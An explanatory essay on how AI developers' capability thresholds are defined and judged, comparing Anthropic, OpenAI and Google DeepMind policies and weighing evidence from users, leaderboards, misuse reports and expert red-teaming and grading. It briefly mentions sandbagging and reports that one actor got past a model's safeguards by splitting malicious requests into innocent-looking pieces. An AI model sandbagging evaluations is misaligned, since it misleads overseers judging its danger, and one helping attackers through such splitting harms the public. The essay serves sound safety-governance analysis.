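# Whose Judgment of AI Capability Should Trigger Safety Commitments

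## Capability thresholds and what has to be judged

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's safety policy calls for stronger protective measures. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and its competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since published their own. The policies cover a few severe dangers, mainly help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over the work of AI research. They began as voluntary promises, but some of their content now overlaps with legal duties in California and the European Union.

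Before any promised measure takes effect, someone has to judge that a model has reached the threshold. When a policy ties a commitment to this capability judgment, the judgment triggers the commitment. It can draw on what everyday users notice, what specialists think, how the model scores on standard tests, or how people perform in experiments with and without the model. These sources sometimes disagree, partly because they measure different things.

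### If-then commitments

People in the field call this structure an if-then commitment. The developer announces that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will take certain steps, and it does so before it has such a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with first proposing such policies. They let a company avoid paying for heavy safeguards on a weak model, while committing it publicly before it has a strong one to sell.

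An if-then commitment needs a test of whether a model has the capability that triggers the response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires security controls and safeguards against misuse if a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The safeguards must be in place before outside release. OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks that it sets in advance. If the results leave doubt, its internal safety panel can ask for "deep dives", which include laboratory studies by outside parties and expert red-teaming (specialists probing the model for dangerous help in their own field). The pass marks only inform the decision, which rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

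The test for whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is the least defined part of the structure, and it has become less defined over time. Anthropic's original policy relied on evaluations specified beforehand. The company dropped this approach in October 2024 because it thought predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The capabilities and most of the responses are therefore written down, but the developer decides at the time what evidence is persuasive enough to trigger a response.

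### How developers word the thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, includes a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, labeled CB-1. A model meets this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, where the weapons could do catastrophic damage. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

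CB-2 covers novel weapons. The model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programs. The model would let this team carry a new agent from design through to use, which would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number (something like hundreds) of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the harm in view is an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

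Anthropic's AI research threshold is met if its models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. To meet the definition of dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much AI help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, such that the trend looks likely to speed up further.

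"Double" here means two years of ordinary progress in one year. In the policy's example, an ordinary year combines three times as much computing power with a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. These gains compound, so a year at double the rate would be roughly a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scale-up. Doubling the yearly multiple to 18 would set the bar far too low. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count either, because it does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

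Anthropic clarified the wording of this definition in April 2026, after readers found that the February text could be taken to mean researchers' productivity, and revised the threshold again in July. The July change addressed the possibility that AI tools could speed research up enormously while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants the threshold to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement. The word "expect" also matters a good deal. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company declared the threshold met on the basis of its forecasts and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models.

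A fourth threshold concerns misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. Whether a system meets this threshold depends as much on how heavily people rely on it and what they give it access to as on what it can do.

OpenAI uses two levels. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one opens a qualitatively new route. For biology, High is close to CB-1 and means that a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Critical means that a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that the model, connected to equipment, completes the whole process without human involvement. Anthropic's CB-2 instead concerns a hypothetical team that lacks a top specialist and uses the model in that person's place,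 so a study of CB-2 would need different participants from a study of whether a model meets OpenAI's definition for experts.

The gap is wider for AI research. OpenAI sets its High threshold at a model impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Its Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but a company whose pace of progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025 and may change, since the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

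Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the 2025 edition, a model reaches the weapons level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift (the change in what people can achieve with a model, compared with what they achieve without it) to add expected harm on a severe scale. For AI research, one level covers a substantial acceleration beyond historical rates, and another covers fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. These are much the same as Anthropic's two routes, except that Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on the acceleration.

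### What a crossing sets off

Until early 2026, the "then" half of Anthropic's policy was, at least on paper, a promise to stop. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which were numbered standards for security and deployment. When a model crossed the relevant threshold, the company had to meet the next standard, and if it was not ready to do so, the promise implied a pause.

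The details changed even in that period. The first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not warrant stronger safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that would prompt further testing. In the same revision it added a threshold for AI research, which it split in March 2025 into one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic could always rewrite the policy, so its promise to stop depended on the company choosing not to change it.

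Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026, changing the "then" part of its if-then commitments. In the policy, the company attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the careless developers set the pace and the careful one loses influence. The company therefore now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will advocate but "cannot commit to following" alone.

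Anthropic's planned response now depends on which threshold is crossed. For CB-1, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as automated filters on the model's inputs and outputs. For CB-2, it will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use and develop early-warning recommendations for policymakers. For the AI research threshold, its plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of internal AI development that AI checks for problems, and systematic tests of the models' behavior. Its recommendation to the industry for that same threshold is much more demanding, since companies would need a strong argument that not even a state-backed team or a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

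Much of the judgment is made through written analysis. Every three to six months the company must publish a risk report that covers its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining danger, and explains why the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, for example, makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and includes a review of that section by Claude. If a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly unredacted version and comment publicly.

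Anthropic still commits to delay, but in narrower circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay, if necessary, to match competitors who all have strong safety measures. In both cases, judging the capability of Anthropic's model is no longer enough. Someone must also judge what rival companies have and how well they protect it, which can't be learned by testing Anthropic's own model.

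*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, gives the change a qualified welcome. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, and it values the new reports for their transparency. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right, and the new policy is more credible because it promises less.

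Anthropic can still pause without a trigger. Since April 2026, its policy has explicitly allowed it to do so whenever it thinks fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in late November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

### Capability, uplift and harm

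The threshold definitions conflate three questions that need different evidence: what the model can do when skilled people try hard to get the most out of it, what a particular kind of person can do with it that they could not do otherwise, and how much harm would follow.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model called Heron with its refusals turned off and good tools available. Heron correctly answers 160 of 200 hard questions about troubleshooting failed experiments, while practicing biologists average 110, so its capability looks alarming.

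The developer then recruits 60 people with undergraduate science degrees and asks them to complete a long but harmless piece of laboratory work. Half have Heron and half have only the internet. Five of the 30 with Heron finish, compared with four of the others. The novices do not know which questions to ask, and they do not always have the manual skill to follow good advice. In a second trial, Heron cuts the time trained microbiologists need from ten weeks to four. The trials therefore show little sign of the novice uplift that CB-1 describes, but they are a clear reason to look harder at CB-2.

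Estimating harm requires further facts about people and safeguards, which can change the expected harm even when Heron's test score and its effect on a microbiologist stay the same. Suppose 50 trained people a year would attempt an attack, and access to Heron raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The expected number of extra successful attacks is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If safeguards deny Heron's help to nine in ten of these people, the figure drops to one a century. If a thief copies the model and removes the safeguards, it returns to one a decade.

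The answers can differ in real cases too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July 2026 were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risks become high.

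How bad an outcome must be to count is also a choice, and OpenAI has chosen differently in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, includes among its risks a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

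One difficulty in judging capability is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools and training. A model that fails a task when asked once may succeed when it can reason at length, use software or try many times. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could extract by testing a version that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because techniques keep improving after the test. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). A model might also underperform on purpose during testing,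 which researchers call sandbagging.

Some of the four candidate sources of judgment bear on these questions more than others. Everyday users know what a model did for them in ordinary work, with the skill and effort they brought to it. Domain experts can probe a model in their own field, grade its answers and forecast what it would let other people do. A benchmark suite scores the model on a fixed set of tasks, with no human user involved. An uplift study compares people who have the model with similar people who do not. None of the four measures catastrophic harm, so any estimate of it also depends on assumptions about who would attempt it and what would stop them.

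### Ruling out and ruling in

A developer rules out a threshold crossing by showing, with a stated level of confidence, that a model is below the threshold, and rules one in by showing that the model is at or above it. A wide range of possible evidence would do neither, leaving the developer unable to establish whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Tests can often help show that a model is below a threshold, but not that it has crossed one. If Heron could not answer elementary questions that any weapon-maker would have to get right, even after thorough elicitation, that would be good evidence that it was below CB-1. If it answered them all, that would show only that one obstacle had gone, and several might remain. OpenAI makes the same point about some of its own tests. A developer that uses a poor score to rule out a capability also has to defend its elicitation, which it would not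 have to do for a real success on a dangerous task, because a poor score may reflect too little effort in testing.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI disclosed that recent evaluations and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. After more testing, it announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The April 2025 framework had called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI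 had specified adequate safeguards, so the company had to quickly judge the safeguards as well as the model.

Developers have taken different approaches when they can neither establish nor rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and how to respond is a matter of policy. OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed because it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence of a crossing. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model was still below the AI research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published an analysis of the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had already promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor.

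## What everyday users can and cannot tell us

When a developer's own tests leave it unsure about a model, it can consult the experience of people who already use such models. Casual users judge what AI can do from ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email or looking something up, often with a free or older model. Their impressions are easy to collect and cover far more situations than any test. But a capability threshold concerns the most a model can do in a dangerous field, and ordinary use rarely comes near that limit.

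### Why impressions diverge

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability", as Axios' *The three realities of AI* reported. He gave two causes. Many people had tried the free tier of ChatGPT some time in the previous year and based their view on that. Even those who paid for the best models might see little change, because the largest recent gains were in technical work such as programming, mathematics and research, and most people ask for searches, writing and advice.

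Karpathy explained the second cause partly by how developers train models. They can automatically reward a model when its program passes a set of tests, but nobody can score an essay as clearly. Technical work is also worth more to business customers, so developers put more effort into it.

On this account, a person laughing at a chatbot's blunder and a programmer watching an agent restructure a codebase may both accurately describe what they saw. They may not know that they are using different models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, although people naturally expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest.

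Surveys support Karpathy's account of who uses which AI systems. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI in March 2026 and found that 49% had not used an AI service in the past week. Of those who had, 62% did no more than one or two quick tasks on their heaviest day. Some 37% had ever used AI for technical work, and 9% had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously, a figure that has probably risen since. Only 4% of all adults paid for ChatGPT themselves, and 1% for Claude. A quarter of users were unsure whether a service had ever switched them to a less capable version. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and almost nobody named agents.

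People on different tiers also use AI for different things. According to Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), 38% of employed users on free tiers used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own access and 76% of those whose employer paid. Skill may be a further cause, beyond the two Karpathy gives. Axios' *America's next class war* reported an Anthropic analysis of over a million conversations, in which people who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10% higher success rate. The choice of task or model did not explain the gap, but Anthropic acknowledged that more capable people may have signed up first.

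It is harder to show that these differences in use cause the differences in opinion. In a May 2026 poll reported in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), the heaviest users differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. But the questions were about trust and policy, and people who trust AI presumably use it more. Heavy users are also not necessarily careful judges, since 58% of them had acted on AI advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. A better test would ask people what current models can do and compare their answers with the models' results, broken down by tier and type of work.

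### What an impression leaves out

Casual users seem to underestimate AI in some cases and overestimate it in others, so a developer can't correct for their error by always adjusting upward. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is some sign that they had guessed low. But in the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants generally overestimated how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice questions were to be correct.

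People also infer one ability from another, which works better when judging other people than when judging AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Someone who reasons this way and sees a model miscount the letters in a word will conclude that it is also poor at virology.

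*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) shows formally that this kind of generalizing can make a better model look worse. Suppose an old model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and its users learn to ask only easy ones. Its successor gets 95% and 40%, which impresses people enough that they ask equal numbers of both. They then see the new model succeed 67.5% of the time, down from 90% with the old one.

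There is weaker evidence for the popular belief that people dismiss AI after one silly mistake. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing diagrams, with errors on one, three or five of ten tasks, and then let them bid for the chance to use it. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Diagrams are a narrow setting, but the result suggests that people respond more to how often a tool fails than to how silly the mistake is.

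Even users who know exactly how often a model fails are poorly placed to judge whether it has crossed a capability threshold. A failure rate describes typical performance, but one success in twenty may be enough for an attacker who can try many times and recognize when an attempt works. Most users have also never tried anything close to the dangerous task and would not recognize a good answer. If they did try, safeguards would often stop them, and they would learn nothing from a refusal about what the model could do without safeguards. AI research is the exception because researchers' ordinary work is the activity being assessed, though skilled workers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up also have problems.

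### Turning preferences into a rating

Preference voting is a more systematic way to collect users' opinions. On the best-known site, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a rating to each model that best accounts for all the votes, using a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

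P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time. Because the method takes account of who beat whom, it can rank two models that have never met.

The rating measures which answers visitors like, averaged over whatever they ask. It only compares models with each other, so no score corresponds to being able to help a novice make a weapon. A model could also gain the ability to substitute for a leading virologist without its rating changing much, because few visitors ask virology questions and fewer can grade the answers.

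A developer can also raise its rating without making a more capable model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many is too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site.

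Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, that a developer gained only about 11 points from private testing after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Arena is right that a 17-point gap is small, since it implies that one copy should beat the other 52% of the time. The larger gains that Singh and colleagues simulated are also hard to rely on, because their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 from testing twenty in another. But the objection about selection holds even if the margins overlap, because choosing the higher of two noisy scores still introduces a bias.

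Tailoring a model to voters' taste is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to measure capability. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which the site complained that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference. Yet The Decoder reported that the operators, responding to criticism of private testing, called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is a reasonable view for a site that helps people choose a chatbot. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions, but marks the resulting scores as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in.

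### What mass use turns up

What users do is a much better reason to listen to them than what they think. A large enough population will try things no tester thought of, including things the developer doesn't want them to try, and the developer can see some of this.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include the use of Claude to write software for conventional weapons such as missiles and armed drones, a category of misuse Anthropic had not reported before. One group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Alongside the report, Anthropic developed new evaluations of this kind of work. Claude refused nine in ten of one Iranian actor's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into small,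 innocent-looking pieces, a weakness that a test posing one alarming question at a time would miss.

The report includes five biology cases, and Anthropic says it knows of no company that had previously published such evidence about its own platform. In one, a researcher in a country where Claude is not available spent weeks planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's automated filters kept the researcher on its weakest models, and the company judged their help limited and mostly clerical. In another, a customer of an unauthorized reseller had a stronger model, Opus 5, draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

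These cases are good evidence that people with relevant expertise want to use frontier models for work that could be used to cause harm, and will evade controls to do it. They are much weaker evidence about capability thresholds. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Drafting a grant application quickly is also far from making a weapon. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, whose capabilities are most in doubt.

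Readers can't estimate a rate of misuse from the report either, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says that they "aren't typical misuse". Some users reached Claude through resellers that mixed many customers' traffic, or through services that keep no record of conversations. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A developer can use such findings to decide what to test next and which safeguards need work, but it can't determine from the number of cases whether a model is past CB-1 or CB-2.

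### When silence is evidence

A related argument is that a model must be below the threshold if it has been out for months and nobody has credibly reported serious harm. METR has used a version of this argument to judge AI research capability. The argument is sound to the extent that a model above the threshold would have led to a report by now.

For frequent, visible harms this can be a strong argument. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator of fake dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people within two weeks. If a new model made some common fraud much easier, victims and investigators would probably notice soon. Suppose that crossing such a threshold would lead to an average of five confirmed reports in six months, and that there would otherwise be none. The chance of no reports after a crossing is then under 1%, so someone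 who started with a 20% probability of a crossing should lower it to about 0.2% after six months without reports.

Biological weapons are very different because successful attacks would be rare even with a model's help. In the earlier hypothetical example, there were 50 would-be attackers a year, and Heron tripled each one's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Over six months, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.075 with that uplift and 0.025 without it, so the chance of seeing none is about 93% with the uplift and 98% without it. After six months with no attack, someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that Heron gave this uplift should lower that to about 19%. Even this small change assumes that people would recognize an attack and connect it to the model, and Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of a virus already in circulation would be hard to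 tell from a natural outbreak.

Safeguards further weaken the inference from everyday use to low capability. If a released model refuses dangerous requests, users may report no dangerous behavior either because the model lacks the ability or because the refusals work. A developer that took the lack of reports as proof of low capability and removed the safeguards might be removing what had prevented the dangerous behavior. User reports also do not cover a stolen copy without safeguards, because nobody has observed one in use.

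The record of public use also begins only after release, so it is useless for a commitment, like OpenAI's, to have safeguards ready before then. If the model turns out to be above the threshold, users will have had the dangerous capability for the whole observation period, and a developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which anyone can then copy and run) cannot take them back.

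If an older model was widely available with weak safeguards and caused no detectable harm, a successor that is no more capable in the relevant field is unlikely to add much risk. But everyday use of the old model cannot establish that the new one is no more capable. The developer has to test both models in that field, with people who know enough to judge the answers.

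## Domain experts as testers, graders and forecasters

Judging a model's answers about viruses takes domain expertise. Developers ask domain experts to red-team a model, to grade the answers or plans that people produce with it, and to forecast what others will be able to do with it. An expert can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. Forecasts are the easiest to check, and when researchers have checked them, they have found large errors.

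### Tacit knowledge

Experts are useful partly because they have tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognize a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how they do it. For laboratory biology, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the examples of an eye for the subtle visual cues that show how a reaction is going and the parts of a protocol that nobody wrote down. A model could learn the missing parts of the protocol if someone wrote them down, but an eye for the cues may come only with practice.

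The argument that tacit knowledge holds back would-be makers of biological weapons rests largely on the history of weapons programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, studied several programs, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. For her later book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she interviewed former scientists from both countries and found that programs rarely achieved their goals, however much they spent. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites estimates of $35 billion for the Soviet program and about $60 million for the weapons efforts of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. According to a *Book review* covering Ouagrham-Gormley's cases, the programs tended to fail because their organizations neither kept tacit knowledge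 nor shared it effectively.

This history helps explain why an expert may see obstacles that a test misses. A written test question often supplies information a beginner would lack, such as that something has gone wrong and which details are relevant. A model that answers correctly can help someone who can describe the problem, but a virologist reading the exchange might point out that a beginner would not have noticed the problem.

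But the history is an imperfect guide to CB-1, because states wanted dependable weapons in quantity and a small group might settle for much less. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Revill and Jefferson, who call tacit knowledge a "somewhat slippery concept", think that information technology has already eroded parts of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees about AI, arguing in an interview summarized by George Mason University (2024) that new tools don't remove the barrier because they create problems that require new expertise to solve.

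The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can manage difficult and dangerous chemistry. It applies less well to biology if, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her book, biological work requires specialized knowledge because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably.

Laboratory trials now suggest that experts are right to say written tests miss real obstacles, but that they do not reliably know where those obstacles are. In a 2024 pilot study with eight people, Anthropic found that everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, including those without AI. In a much larger trial in 2025, 153 novices attempted relatively safe laboratory tasks with or without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that keeping cells alive, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor,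 was much easier than the researchers had anticipated. More than half the participants managed it with only the internet. Other tasks were considerably harder than the experts they consulted had suggested. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so video may convey some of what text cannot.

### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise. Plaisance and Kennedy, in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, summarize the latter as the ability to speak a discipline's language without being able to practice it. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the origins of this idea. Collins, who spent decades among gravitational wave physicists, is a good example. In one experiment, a panel of physicists could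 not reliably tell his written answers to technical questions from those of a real colleague.

Goddiksen argues in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* that the two sociologists draw the distinction inconsistently and too vaguely, but the distinction is still useful for thinking about capability thresholds. A language model can plainly talk about virology, but CB-1 depends on whether that talk enables someone else to do the work.

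The distinction also matters for choosing judges. A biosecurity policy specialist with only interactional expertise can tell whether a plan sounds like something a virologist would write, but language models are very good at sounding right. To catch a plan that sounds right but would fail in practice, a developer needs someone who has done similar work and seen it fail.

Contributory expertise still isn't enough for CB-1, because the threshold concerns what people with basic training can do. Few virologists have watched a beginner work for two months with only a chatbot for help, though most have seen graduate students learn under supervision. For CB-2, the problem is that world-leading specialists are the people best placed to judge whether a model can stand in for them, so a developer would have to recruit some of them to assess whether they can be replaced.

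Interactional expertise is more useful to whoever has to combine the evidence. Nobody has a practitioner's expertise in all of virology, AI testing and terrorism, so the person judging capability has to be able to talk to experts in each field. But being able to talk to them doesn't settle what to do when they contradict each other. A review in American Scientist described Collins and Evans's idea of interactional expertise as promising but no help to an official who has to choose between experts.

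### Probing a model

A good red-teamer knows which questions matter, presses the model when its answer is vague, and recognizes useful details that a layperson would miss. Red-teaming can therefore find dangers that nobody thought to include in a test. But the results reflect the expert's knowledge as well as the model's. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions and reject wrong answers, whereas novices may not know that an answer is wrong or what to ask next. A model that impresses an expert may therefore be less useful to a novice.

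Experts can also make the opposite error, because knowing biology doesn't teach anyone how to get the most out of a model. In the wet-lab trial, some participants hardly used AI at all, and METR notes that 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. These were novices, but a professor who rarely uses AI could easily do the same. It's unclear how much this mattered, since participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. A developer can reduce the problem by pairing each biologist with a professional model tester and giving them a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

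A few experts can also miss a capability that a model has. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, can give dangerous help, and each expert who spends a day with it has a 20% chance of discovering this. If five experts work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 20 experts, it is about 1%. Five experts finding nothing is therefore a poor basis for ruling out the capability. If one of them does find it and documents it well, that can be strong evidence even if the other four found nothing.

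### Grading plans and answers

Graders can catch a mistake that would make an otherwise convincing plan fail. In trials Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense experts then scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical errors. But the experts graded only written plans, and Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because a real attacker would also need materials, persistence and tacit knowledge.

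Some graders are stricter than others. This matters little when the same people mark every plan without knowing who had the model, because a strict grader lowers both groups' scores. It matters much more when a developer compares a score with a fixed pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60, Heron's plans would average 62 points if every qualified expert graded them, and individual graders' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average strictness of a three-person panel then has a standard deviation of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points, so more than a third of such panels would put Heron below the mark.

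A shared rubric reduces this variation, and publishing each grader's scores separately would let outsiders see how much remains. RAND (2024), which ran an early study of whether AI helped people plan biological attacks, wanted future work to involve more researchers and to remove "unhelpful sources of variability" from the testing. The participants were one such source. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes that the 45 people in the study varied in their knowledge of both biology and language models.

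Models may also become more capable than the experts who grade them. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test of virology troubleshooting. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. A specialist grading alone could easily reject a correct answer because it is unfamiliar, or accept an answer with a subtle flaw. For questions this hard, a developer needs several graders to agree on an answer, or someone to test it in a laboratory.

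### Forecasts of AI's progress in virology

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, published what it called the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only.

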